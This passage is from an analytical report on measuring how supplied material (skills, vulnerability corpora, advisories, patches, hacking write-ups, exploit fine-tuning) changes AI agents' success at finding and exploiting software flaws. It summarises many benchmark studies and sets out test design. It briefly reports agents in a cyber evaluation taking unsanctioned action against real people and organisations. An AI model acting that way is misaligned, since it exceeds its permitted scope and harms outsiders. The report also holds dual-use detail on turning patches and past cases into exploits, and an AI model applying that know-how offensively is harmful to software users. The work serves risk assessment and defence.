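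1. *Fix the model and the harness.* Record the exact versions and change only the supplied material. Wang and colleagues warn that providers can update a model without changing its name. Alternating runs with and without the material, instead of finishing one arm before starting the other, would spread the effect of such a change over both.
2. *Choose flaws disclosed after the training cutoff.* Otherwise the model may simply remember the answer. This is called contamination, and it can bias the result in either direction. If the model remembers the flaw, the baseline is too high and the material looks useless. If the corpus contains the flaw, the material looks far too good. So the corpus also has to end before the test flaws became public. Wang and colleagues took theirs from January to April 2026. GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, but GLM-5.1's was January 2026, so it may have seen some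 of the earliest ones.
3. *Block answer lookup.* Cut off the network and check the logs afterwards. This also protects outsiders: in July 2026, agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation, as AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed. For a baseline with web search, the assessor could supply a saved copy of the relevant pages from before the flaws became public.
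4. *Run every arm on the same targets.* Some programs are much easier to break than others. With the same targets and budget in each arm, this difference largely cancels out. People would remember a target from their first attempt, which is why trials with humans use matched pairs instead.
5. *Grade exploits separately from plausible reports.* Wang and colleagues use three tiers: an exploit that demonstrably causes the harm, code that reaches the flaw without causing the harm, and a correct description with no working evidence. The choice affects the result. With the playbook, GLM-5.1 identified 42 of the target flaws instead of 36, but its working exploits rose from 18 to 31.
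6. *Count false positives and costs.* An attacker who has to check fifty false alarms to find one real flaw may be no better off. The cost should include that checking time as well as the model's fees.

Wang and colleagues gave no credit for real flaws other than the one they were looking for. This makes scoring unambiguous, but it leaves out other flaws that an attacker could use. The assessor should verify these findings and count them separately.

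Graders should not know which arm a result came from. Someone has to remove any quotations from WooYun cases as well as the label, because the quotations also reveal the arm. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge every result, including its own. They had it run the exploits, which limits how far a favourable judge could inflate the top tier, but a judge that was not itself being tested would be better.

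A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of GPT-5.4's findings with the playbook and found no false positives, but if the true rate were 11 percent, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty. They also report a median cost of about $2 per case for that arm, but the cost per success depends on the mean, which a few very long runs can push well above the median.

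### Adding a placebo

A skill gives the model knowledge, but it also adds text to the context, and any added text may make the model work longer or distract it from the code. To separate these effects, the assessor can add a third arm with a placebo that matches the real skill's length and layout but lacks the content under test. For a skill on access checks, the placebo might be a guide to the accounting rules behind invoices, cut to the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The placebo should load in the same way as the real skill, and the logs should show that the agent opened it.

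Suppose the agent exploits 30 percent of the targets with no added text, 26 percent with the placebo and 36 percent with the skill. The skill's content then adds 10 percentage points over the placebo, but an attacker who installs the skill gains only 6, because they would otherwise have installed nothing. Uplift is therefore the difference between the skill and no added text, while the comparison with the placebo helps explain why the skill works.

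An irrelevant placebo can't show whether the particular cases in a corpus matter, so the assessor could add a second placebo of general security advice of the same length. If this advice helps as much as the corpus, the benefit comes from reminding the model to think about security, which an attacker can do without downloading anything. Alternatively, the assessor could let the model write its own playbook before it starts, since any attacker with the model could do the same.

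### How many runs are enough

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 180-run study that shows how easily a test can be too small. The agent solved 35 of 45 attempts (77.8 percent) with minimal documentation and 39 of 45 (86.7 percent) with the fullest set. A real difference of 8.9 points would matter, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, so the study can't distinguish a skill that helps the agent from one that hinders it.

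To plan a better test, suppose that the true rates are exactly those two. A common standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (the power) while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of runs needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 35/45 and p₂ = 39/45, the bracket is 0.2884 and the squared difference is 0.0079, so n is about 287 per arm. With 45 runs per arm, the power was only about 20 percent. Four out of five such studies would miss the effect.

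Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. If the skill raised the rate by half as much, to 82.2 percent, the test would need almost 1,270 runs per arm.

The formula assumes independent runs, but attempts at the same target tend to succeed or fail together. In the 180-run study, each arm attempted each of 15 challenges three times. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per target and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same target. With three runs per target and a correlation of 0.5, the 287 runs per arm become 574, spread over about 192 targets.

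That correction is for arms with different targets. If both arms use the same targets, the assessor can compare results target by target, and only the targets where the arms disagree carry information about the difference. With one run per arm on each target, the number of targets needed is

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²)]² / d²,

where d is the difference in success rates and ψ is the share of targets on which the arms disagree. If they disagree on one target in five, 197 targets are enough. But pairing can't make 15 challenges represent all software. If a skill helps with payment flaws and not with memory errors, running the same 15 challenges a hundred times each won't show how it performs on other kinds of flaw.

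Adding a placebo to the simple design brings the total to 861 runs. At $2 each, they would cost about $1,700, or more if a few runs are very expensive. Human trials are harder to enlarge. If 20 percent of novices could finish RAND's easiest chain unaided, detecting an 18-percentage-point improvement would take about 96 novices in each group, more than either arm of the trial had across all skill levels. The trial's lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence that AI did not help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an extreme case, a laboratory trial that found no evidence of uplift with eight participants.

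### Ceilings and floors

An agent that already solves 77.8 percent of its challenges can improve by at most 22.2 points, however good the skill is. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling may explain their result. tanweai's evaluation left even less room for improvement.

Targets can also be too hard. Nearly everyone failed RAND's harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains could show little about uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with 153 novices, 5.2 percent of those with language models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Partial scores help because they can measure progress even when participants don't finish.

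Targets of suitable difficulty soon become too easy as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. A skill tested there might have seemed useless with either model, because the network was too hard for the older one and too easy for the newer one.

To avoid this, the assessor should first run a pilot without the material and keep the targets that the agent exploits perhaps 30 to 70 percent of the time. The assessor should then discard the pilot results and measure the baseline again. Otherwise, the chosen targets will include some where the agent was merely unlucky in the pilot, and it will appear to improve on those whatever material it is given.

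### When weak models seem to gain most

The same kind of luck can make skills appear to help weak models more than strong ones. *The Agent Is Not the Scanner*, by the security blogger shad0wmazt3r, reports a correlation of −0.81 between eleven models' baseline scores and their gains from skills. Regression to the mean produces part of such a correlation regardless of whether the skills help. A model that was unlucky in its baseline runs gets a low score and will probably do better next time, while a lucky one will probably do worse.

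Let a model's baseline score be X = T + e, where T is its true ability and e is luck. Its score with the skill is Y = T + k + e′, where k is the same true gain for every model and e′ is fresh luck. The measured gain is

Y − X = k + e′ − e.

The baseline contains +e and the gain contains −e, so they move in opposite directions even though every model benefits equally. If luck varies equally in both rounds, the expected correlation is

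−√((1 − R) / 2),

where R is the share of the variation in baseline scores that comes from true ability. If half the variation is luck, the correlation is −0.5. If all of it is luck, it is about −0.71.

The reported −0.81 is stronger than either, so there may be a real effect as well. But if luck alone produced a correlation of −0.5, a sample of only eleven models would still give −0.81 or stronger about one time in twenty.

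An assessor can avoid the problem by ranking the models on one baseline run and measuring the gain against others. With three baseline runs per model, one can be used for the ranking and the other two for the gain, so that bad luck in the ranking run does not affect the gain. The assessor can also compare the gain with the average of X and Y instead of with X. If every model truly gains the same amount and luck varies equally in both rounds, the expected correlation between the gain and that average is zero.

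## Weighing information about one particular flaw

In the tests described so far, the agent has no access to the target's own advisory, patch or proof of concept, but real attackers can usually read these once a flaw is public.

Suppose the firm behind the invoice application publishes an advisory saying that customers can read each other's invoices in version 3.1. An attacker then knows the flaw exists but still has to find the right page and work out the right request. The patch would show them the line that lacked the access check, and a proof of concept would give them the request. Twenty old cases from other billing programs would only have suggested trying other invoice numbers, and the attacker might have spent a day doing that in a program without the flaw.

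Let f be the chance that an agent finds the flaw unaided, and e the chance that it exploits a flaw it has found. Without information it succeeds with probability fe. With information that ends the search completely, it succeeds with probability e. The gain is

e − fe = e(1 − f).

An advisory adds little for an agent that can't exploit any flaws or one that finds them all by itself. It adds the most for an agent that is good at exploiting flaws but bad at finding them. Better models improve at both, so progress could raise or lower an advisory's value.

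### The studies of 2024 and 2025

GPT-4 seemed much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 15 known flaws in websites, container software and Python packages, with access to a browser, a terminal and web search. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) when given the CVE description, but only one (7 percent) without it. Nine other models exploited none, even with the description.

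The test covered only 15 flaws, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 62 to 96 percent with the description and from 1 to 30 percent without it. The headline success rate is generous because it counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, as judged by hand. A single attempt worked 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 probably wasn't recalling exploits from its training data, because 11 of the flaws became public after its training cutoff and it exploited nine of those. However, the agent could search the web, and the success rates don't separate exploits it worked out itself from any it found in a public write-up.

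Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of the five. With f = 5/15 and e = 13/15, the formula predicts about four exploits. So the description did more than identify the flaw. Part of the reason may be that the agent took about as many actions without the description (21 on average) as with it (24), so the actions it spent searching were not available for exploiting. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model's limited context was partly responsible.

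The gap was much smaller in the next study. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, tested three agents running GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications, with five attempts at each. An attack succeeded if it achieved any of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a secret database table, and a program checked the result. The best success rate was 25 percent with the public description and 13 percent without, or about ten flaws and five. (The paper's introduction gives 13 percent for runs with the description, which conflicts with its results section.)

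The two studies' results differ partly because they scored success differently. Fang and colleagues gave credit only for the flaw they had chosen, while Zhu and colleagues accepted any way in. One agent, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions because it found easier flaws than the ones described. In a payroll program, for example, it got in through the login form, although the CVE entry described a flaw on another page. Any way in is enough for an attacker who just wants access, so a test that credits only the listed flaw overstates how much the description helps that attacker.

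The descriptions also didn't lower the average cost per task, which stayed the same for one agent and rose slightly for the other two, perhaps because agents investigate further once they have a lead. CVE-Bench can't give a precise estimate because it used one model and the difference was about five flaws. Its fixed list of goals could also miss other successful attacks.

### CyberGym's four levels

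Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built a far larger test, with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. It has four levels, depending on what the agent receives:

- **Level 0:** the source code of the vulnerable version.
- **Level 1:** the code and a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words.
- **Level 2:** also a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed.
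- **Level 3:** also the patch and the patched source code.

The agent succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. Such an input is a proof of concept, not an exploit. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3.5 percent of tasks at level 0 and 9.4 percent at level 1, and giving it stack traces and patches raised its success rate well above that.

Level 0 underestimates what an uninformed agent can do, because an agent that finds a flaw other than the target usually gets no credit. When Wang, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 431 projects without any descriptions, it found 22 flaws that nobody had reported.

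There is some disagreement about which level is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 because levels 2 and 3 reveal parts of the solution. That makes sense for a developer reproducing a problem from a bug report. An attacker targeting users who haven't updated an open-source program can read the patch, so level 3 is closer to the attacker's situation.

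CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++, so it would not include a flaw like the one in the invoice application. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) applies the same idea to running websites. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the site's address, and at the highest it also learns which pages are vulnerable and what type of flaw they have.

Strong models now pass most level 1 tasks. The best result in the 2025 paper was 22.0 percent, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) ran GLM-5.3, a successor to the open-source GLM-5.1, on all 1,507 tasks with up to four hours for each, and it passed 85.3 percent. Some of those passes crashed the program through a different flaw, and counting only crashes from the intended flaw lowers the figure to 78.8 percent. Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 22.4 percent of the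 tasks, such as a description and patch for one flaw paired with a crash report from another. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, warns that a difference between 90 and 95 percent may only reflect tuning to the benchmark. Because strong models already score so high at level 1, the higher levels can't show much about how further information helps them.

### Working from the patch alone

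A patch can reveal a flaw even if nobody publishes a description. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the commit that fixed each of 100 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A commit contains the code change and usually a message from the developer. With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent crashed the unpatched kernel in 56 cases, taking 12 minutes on average when it succeeded. Including failed attempts, the cost was about $7 per reproduced flaw. The success rate was 52 percent for flaws patched after the model's training cutoff and 59 percent for earlier ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

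When Pu and colleagues removed the developers' messages and left only the code, the agent reproduced 39 flaws instead of 56. It failed on 23 that it had reproduced with the messages and reproduced 6 that it had missed. If the messages made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 400 trials, so a few sentences of explanation helped the agent considerably, even though it had the patch. In most of the messages, the developers acknowledged a bug that someone could trigger but didn't explain how to trigger it.

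Many companies release updates only as compiled programs, which don't contain readable source code. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, tested whether agents could work from those. The agents received the old and new versions of a program, with names and debugging information stripped out, and no description. They had to crash the old version but not the new one, and separately to break into a server running the old version and retrieve a secret. The results for 100 flaws were:

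| Model | Reproduced the flaw | Broke in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

Wijayadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 on 20 of the tasks without the patched version. It reproduced 11 flaws, compared with 18 when it had the patched version, and broke in twice instead of five times. Three extra break-ins in 20 tasks could be luck, but the seven extra reproductions are harder to explain that way. If the numbers held up, a break-in would cost about $366 without the patched version and $126 with it.

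Agents sometimes kept looking for flaws after seeing a patch. GPT-5.6 reviewed the logs of all 26 successful break-ins, some its own and the rest by Claude Opus 5. It judged that in 17 of them the patch had pointed directly to the exploited flaw, and that in seven others the patch had only influenced where the agent looked. In four of those seven, the agent decided that the patched flaw was too weak to be useful and looked for a better one.

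Adding a written description to the patch made little difference. Across 50 tasks, it changed the number of flaws reproduced from 45 to 43 for GPT-5.6 and from 32 to 35 for Kimi K3. A description could still save a weaker model a lot of time on a particular flaw. In one case, Kimi K3 broke in after 2.6 hours and $9 with the description, but failed after 10.7 hours and $56 without it.

### Exploitation after the search is over

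*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could exploit flaws that they did not have to find themselves. For each of 898 flaws, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to write an exploit that ran code without permission. A second agent checked that the exploit used the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 flaws (17 percent), GPT-5.5 with 120 (13 percent) and GLM-5.1 with four.

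Even an attacker with a proof of concept therefore still had most of the work to do, at least for memory errors in May 2026. This also explains how GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of the flaws it was tested on in 2024, when much stronger models managed 20 percent or less in the newer tests. Fang and colleagues mostly used web flaws, which can be as easy to exploit as the missing check in the invoice application, while the newer tests mostly used memory errors. For a flaw like the missing check, an attacker can get most of what they need from the advisory.

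Real targets may be harder still, because these main results come from programs with some or all of the usual protections against memory attacks turned off. GPT-5.6 had broken into 20 programs, but when Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt them with standard protections, the model broke into only two. Both teams also ran their main tests with the models' safeguards disabled, so an attacker using a commercial model might do worse.

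### Has the gap narrowed?

Whether information about a flaw has become more or less useful to agents depends on how one measures the benefit. In 2025, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5 percent of CyberGym's flaws with no information and 9.4 percent with a description. In late 2026, GPT-5.6 reproduced 55 percent of a small set of flaws with no information and 90 percent with the patched program. The ratio of informed to uninformed success fell from 2.7 to 1.6, but the gap grew from 6 percentage points to 35.

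The comparison is rough because the second test gave the agent compiled programs instead of source code, used a different kind of hint, allowed a much larger budget, and had only 20 tasks. But the rise in the uninformed agent's success is too large to be sampling error. These agents used to almost never find the flaw without help, and now they often do.

The evidence on working exploits is too limited to show a trend. The CyberBinGym comparison is between only two break-ins and five, and the older studies used different kinds of flaws. Settling the question would require testing an old model and a new one on the same recent flaws, with and without the descriptions, and counting any successful attack.

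### What restricting a copy would change

Fang and colleagues found a gap of 80 percentage points between GPT-4's results with a vulnerability's description and without it. That gap doesn't measure the uplift from putting an advisory in a corpus, because an attacker who can't get the description from the corpus can look it up in the public CVE list. The copy's uplift is therefore close to zero, however useful the description is, and deleting it might delay the attacker by a minute. An operation like APT45's, which sent a model thousands of prompts about known CVEs, might save more time by having the records in one organized archive, but the information would still be public.

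A copy matters more if it reaches attackers before the public version does, or contains details that the public version lacks. In an invented example, 10,000 firms run the invoice application, and each week half of those that haven't installed the patch do so. An attacker with a working exploit on the day the patch is released can reach all 10,000 firms, while one who needs two more weeks can reach 2,500. A leaked report could save an attacker those two weeks without improving the attacker's success rate against any single firm. If it leaked before there was a patch, no firm could protect itself by updating.

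Withholding the explanation of a flaw protects users less once the patch is out. Pu and colleagues note that Linux fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions people run, while their agent needed only minutes to reproduce a flaw. A vaguer commit message would have stopped the agent in some cases, but it might also leave administrators unaware that the update is urgent. Releasing only compiled updates doesn't hide the flaw either, since GPT-5.6 reproduced 88 of 100 flaws from such updates in about two hours each.

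Withholding a proof of concept after the patch mainly hinders attackers with weaker models, because the strongest models can often write their own. How much it hinders those attackers depends on the flaw. GLM-5.1 could do almost nothing with the proofs of concept in ExploitGym, so withholding them would make little difference to an attacker using that model. But a script that fetches somebody else's invoice is already most of an attack, and anyone could run it.

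An assessor should check whether a corpus contains any records of flaws that are still unpatched or unpublished, or proofs of concept that aren't available elsewhere. Even old records can describe unpatched flaws. WooYun's reports name the companies whose sites had the flaws, so an old report is still target-specific information about any company that never fixed its site.

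## Weighing collections of past vulnerabilities

Most records in a vulnerability corpus describe flaws in products other than the one under attack. These records help an attacker only if the model can apply a lesson from one program to another and would not have produced it without the record. Researchers have mostly tested this with retrieval systems. Some label code as vulnerable or safe, and others attack practice targets.

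### How Vul-RAG uses old flaws

Vul-RAG, a retrieval system from 2024, stores lessons from old flaws instead of the flawed code. GPT-3.5 compared 2,317 vulnerable functions from the Linux kernel with their patched versions and wrote a record of each flaw. The records leave out the names of variables and functions so that they can match code in other programs.

Suppose the corpus includes a flaw in a payroll program that let any employee open a colleague's payslip. The record would have three parts:

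- *Function:* returns a stored document to a logged-in user who supplies its number.
- *Cause:* fetches the document without checking who owns it.
- *Fix:* compares the owner with the logged-in user before returning the document.

When Vul-RAG examines the invoice application, its search matches a description of the invoice lookup to the payslip record. Vul-RAG flags the invoice code if it has the cause described in that record and lacks the fix. Otherwise it tries the next record, up to three in total, and clears the code if none match.

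Checking code for a recorded fix can cause false alarms, because developers can often repair a flaw in several ways. The invoice developer might make the database query return only the customer's own invoices. The page would then be safe, but a model looking for the comparison described in the payslip record might still flag it. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) reports that Vul-RAG's developers traced many false alarms to mismatches like this.

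### What pairwise accuracy measures

Pairwise accuracy, or c, is the share of pairs in which a system flags the vulnerable function and clears the patched one. Let r be the share that the system gets backwards, and b the share in which it flags both functions. The true positive rate is then c + b and the false positive rate is r + b, so

true positive rate − false positive rate = c − r.

This difference shows whether a system can tell the two functions apart. For a system that flips a coin for each function, c and r are both 0.25. For one that flags everything, both are zero. Neither system can tell the functions apart, but their pairwise accuracies are 0.25 and 0. A system that scores below 0.25 may therefore just be giving both functions the same answer most of the time, rather than doing worse than guessing.

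### Replicating Vul-RAG

Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer reran Vul-RAG on its 586 test pairs, using open-weight models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.26, the same as Vul-RAG's developers had reported. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 0.22 rather than the reported 0.30, though it ran out of memory on 21 pairs. Newer and larger models hardly did better. The best score was 0.29, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters tied with one of 30 billion at 0.25.

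The replication describes this as a plateau only slightly above the 0.25 expected from random guessing, which slightly understates the system's performance. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the true positive rate and the share of patched functions it cleared averaged 0.59, so the true positive rate was 0.18 higher than the false positive rate. Since the share of pairs it got right (c) was 0.26, the share it got backwards (r) must have been about 0.08. A ratio of about three to one is very unlikely to be luck with 586 pairs. But the system gave both functions the same answer in the other two-thirds of the pairs.

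Flaws in permissions and access control, the group closest to the invoice example, were the easiest. Qwen2.5-Coder got 49 percent of those pairs right, although there were only 31 of them. It got 20 percent right for faulty input checks, which often depend on code elsewhere in the program. The replication didn't test the models without retrieval, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the records.

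### Six systems on the same test

The September 2026 study by Kaniewski and colleagues, which shares two authors with the replication, covered Vul-RAG and five other systems. The team found 31 studies of retrieval for detecting vulnerabilities, but only six provided everything needed to rerun them.

Four of the six had published results for open-weight models. Llama-VD's new results nearly matched the published ones, and Vul-RAG's were within 2.5 percent. SVD-Bench's differed by more than 5 percent on Python and Java, in one case by 58 percent. LLM4Vuln's also differed by more than 5 percent, but the original used GPT-4.1 for some steps and the team had to substitute smaller models. The other two, GRACE and *VulTriage* (2026), had used only proprietary models.

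The team then ran every system except LLM4Vuln on pairs from a dataset called PrimeVul. These are the averages for the five models that worked with all of them:

| System | What it retrieves | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vul-RAG | Function, cause and fix of old flaws | 0.20 |
| VulTriage | Descriptions and examples from the CWE list | 0.12 |
| SVD-Bench | Similar code | 0.08 |
| Llama-VD | Similar code | 0.08 |
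| GRACE | Similar code | 0.03 |

The systems that retrieve explanations did better than those that retrieve similar code, though the two groups also differ in other ways. The benchmark compares retrieval systems with each other, not with the same models working alone, so it doesn't measure uplift.

The number of cases in a corpus is a poor guide to how much it helps, partly because a large corpus can be a poor match for the target. LLM4Vuln's corpus had 920 entries, but only 60 concerned types of flaw that appeared in its test. Vul-RAG did slightly better with three-quarters of its records than with all of them, though the difference may be chance. Its pairwise accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.36 when a newer model wrote the records again.

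### Why relevant records were not enough

Kaniewski and colleagues built Vul-RAG's corpus from the test flaws themselves to make retrieval nearly perfect, yet average pairwise accuracy was only 0.51. The corpus contained the cause and fix of each flaw the model was supposed to find, which is closer to providing the target's advisory and a summary of its patch than to providing old cases from other products. Records of other flaws would presumably help less, so 0.51 is roughly the highest average these models could reach in Vul-RAG with such records.

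Some of the shortfall came from weak models. With the same corpus, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.13 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.73. Another likely cause is that Vul-RAG flags a function if any of its records seems to match. If each record has a 20 percent chance of a false match, checking three records gives a 49 percent chance of flagging safe code.

The models in the study had 3 to 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might use the records better, but a stronger model doesn't guarantee a good result. In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 examine 100 vulnerable and 102 patched Python functions, with and without similar examples retrieved from a collection of 1,199. Retrieval lowered the true positive rate from 92.0 to 82.7 percent and the false positive rate from 94.1 to 85.0 percent.

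With or without retrieved examples, the system flagged patched functions about two percentage points more often than vulnerable ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. Retrieval only made it raise fewer alarms, which caused it to miss nine more flaws in every hundred. An attacker who can test alarms with little effort would therefore do better without retrieval here. The system was also unusually prone to raising alarms, because a warning from either of two helper agents was enough to trigger one.

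### Tasks where retrieval helped more

Retrieval seems to help more with naming a flaw's type. In *MulVul* (2026), retrieved examples raised the macro-F1 score for this task from 21.80 to 34.56 out of 100. Macro-F1 counts both missed flaws and false alarms and gives every type equal weight. Knowing the type may help a tester, but identifying it is a different task from telling vulnerable code and its patched version apart.

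Past cases can also help with repair, since the repairer already knows where the flaw is and needs a way to fix it. In *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* (2026), an agent repaired 46 flaws with retrieved records and 30 without them. The same collection of cases could therefore help a defender writing patches more than an attacker searching for flaws.

*An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Based Approaches for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Saju, Muhtadi and Azim, 2026) reports that retrieval from the CWE list and other sources raised the F1 score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 0.67 to 0.85. The model had to decide whether a code change fixed a vulnerability, and its prompt included the code before and after the change, the developer's message and, where available, the CVE number. Somebody looking for an unknown flaw has no fix, message or CVE number to work from, so the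 result is weak evidence about finding new vulnerabilities.

### Write-ups in hacking competitions

Tests of offensive security work often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string called the flag. Players publish write-ups of their solutions, and these make a natural corpus.

*CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) added retrieval to an agent called D-CIPHER, in which a planner divides a challenge into tasks and executors carry them out. The main corpus had 1,298 write-ups and excluded any from the competition that supplied the test challenges. Before an executor started a task, the system searched the corpus and turned what it found into a hint. It then checked the hint against the retrieved text and tried again if the hint contained anything invented, as 72.7 percent of hints did.

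With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved the following numbers of challenges out of 200:

| Supplied material | Solved |
|---|---|
| None (D-CIPHER) | 38 (19%) |
| Write-ups, during execution | 42 (21%) |
| Write-ups, during execution, with a graph of related concepts | 44 (22%) |
| Write-ups, during planning | 34 (17%) |
| Code snippets | 35 (17.5%) |
| Attack payloads | 32 (16%) |
| All three collections | 31 (15.5%) |

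Write-ups about one cipher can help a model break another. One challenge used a broken version of the RC4 cipher, and the search found write-ups about other ciphers with a similar flaw, in which the stream of numbers that hides the message was reused. With these hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the challenge, which none of the other agents in the comparison had done.

But the overall gain from the write-ups was only four to six challenges. When Shao and colleagues compared three agents, CRAKEN solved eight challenges that the others did not, and D-CIPHER solved four that the others did not. If CRAKEN and D-CIPHER were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39 percent of the time. Retrieval also raised the average cost per solved challenge from $0.52 to $0.68. It made GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 slightly worse.

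Shao and colleagues suggest that write-ups helped more during execution because an executor needs specific details, while a planner relies more on the model's general ability. This is plausible. Six of the eight extra successes came from reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), but differences of this size could be chance. The agent solved fewer challenges with the payload collection than with no material at all, even though the collection looks more dangerous than a set of write-ups.

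*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains with CTFAgent, which retrieves lessons both when the model reads the code and when it proposes an attack. CTFAgent also has better tools than the baseline agent, including a stronger decompiler. On 100 fairly easy challenges, the baseline solved 39 and CTFAgent solved 73. CTFAgent solved 59 without retrieval and 61 without the better tools, so removing either one reduced the number solved by about the same amount.

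CTFAgent solved 18 of 200 harder challenges. It solved 13 without retrieval and 8 without the better tools. The tools mattered more on these challenges, so the corpus accounts for only part of CTFAgent's improvement.

Some of the gain from retrieval may also come from overlap between the corpus and the test. Ji and colleagues chose write-ups that were long enough, contained only text and described the challenge, but these criteria don't exclude write-ups of the test challenges. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns of a similar problem when researchers train and test agents on challenges from the same competitions.

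### Knowing a lesson and using it

Ji and colleagues also tested whether models had already learned what was in the write-ups. They used GPT-4 to turn 1,084 write-ups into questions and asked each one in multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-4o answered 87.8 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 50.7 percent of the open-ended ones, which required it to suggest a method itself. This supports Google's idea that priming helps a model to prioritise information it has already learned. However, open-ended questions are also harder for other reasons, such as not providing a list to guess from.

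These results come from older models. CTFAgent's main tests used GPT-4 Turbo, and CRAKEN did best with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, scored 19.68 percent on CRAKEN's benchmark in an ordinary coding harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same in D-CIPHER, CRAKEN's baseline, so an attacker could now match that baseline with a fairly small, downloadable model.

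The old scores may also partly reflect memorized solutions. *CTFusion* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told D-CIPHER not to use prior knowledge of the specific challenge. With two newer models, its success rate on the same benchmark fell from 13.6 to 9.7 percent. The drop suggests that some successes without the instruction came from memory, though the instruction could also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

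### Newer tests of offensive agents

*ChainAgent* (2026) offers stronger evidence that supplied knowledge can help a recent model. Its system looks for flaws in PHP web applications that an attacker could chain together, using one to create the conditions for exploiting the next. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the system found 136 real flaws and raised 9 false alarms. Without its knowledge about searching for vulnerabilities, it found 109 and raised 20 false alarms.

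Unlike the examples in Rajan's test, this knowledge improved both numbers. One reason may be that ChainAgent can search through an application, so advice about where to look is more likely to help it than to help a model that labels one function at a time. The knowledge is a set of lessons from past flaws about what to look for, starting from what an attack needs. The result shows that such lessons can help an agent, but it doesn't show that thousands of raw records would have the same effect.

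An agent can also build its own collection. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores patterns of flaws, strategies and technical steps from earlier tasks and uses them in later ones, and reports that this memory contributed to the system's results. An attacker who runs such a system for months could build up a private collection that no publisher controls.

### Training a small model on exploits

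An attacker can also use a corpus to change a model's weights. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on exploits for more than 4,500 known flaws. Public exploits are often incomplete or badly organised, so the researchers first had a stronger model rewrite them and add its reasoning.

The trained model then attempted exploits for 46 other flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with a published exploit and scored it out of 26. The average score rose about 42.5 percent, from 6.58 before training to 9.38 after, which is still only 36 percent of the maximum.

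Nobody ran the exploits, so the study doesn't show how many worked before or after training. A working exploit and one with a single fatal mistake could get similar scores, and 42.5 percent more points doesn't mean 42.5 percent more break-ins. The points also reward things that an attacker may not want:

| What GPT-5.2 judged | Maximum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding destructive actions | 4 | 1.93 | 2.80 |
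| Reproducibility | 5 | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| Documentation | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Clear logic | 3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Implementation quality | 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Attacking the right flaw in the right way | 5 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Proof of success | 4 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| Guarding against unintended use | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

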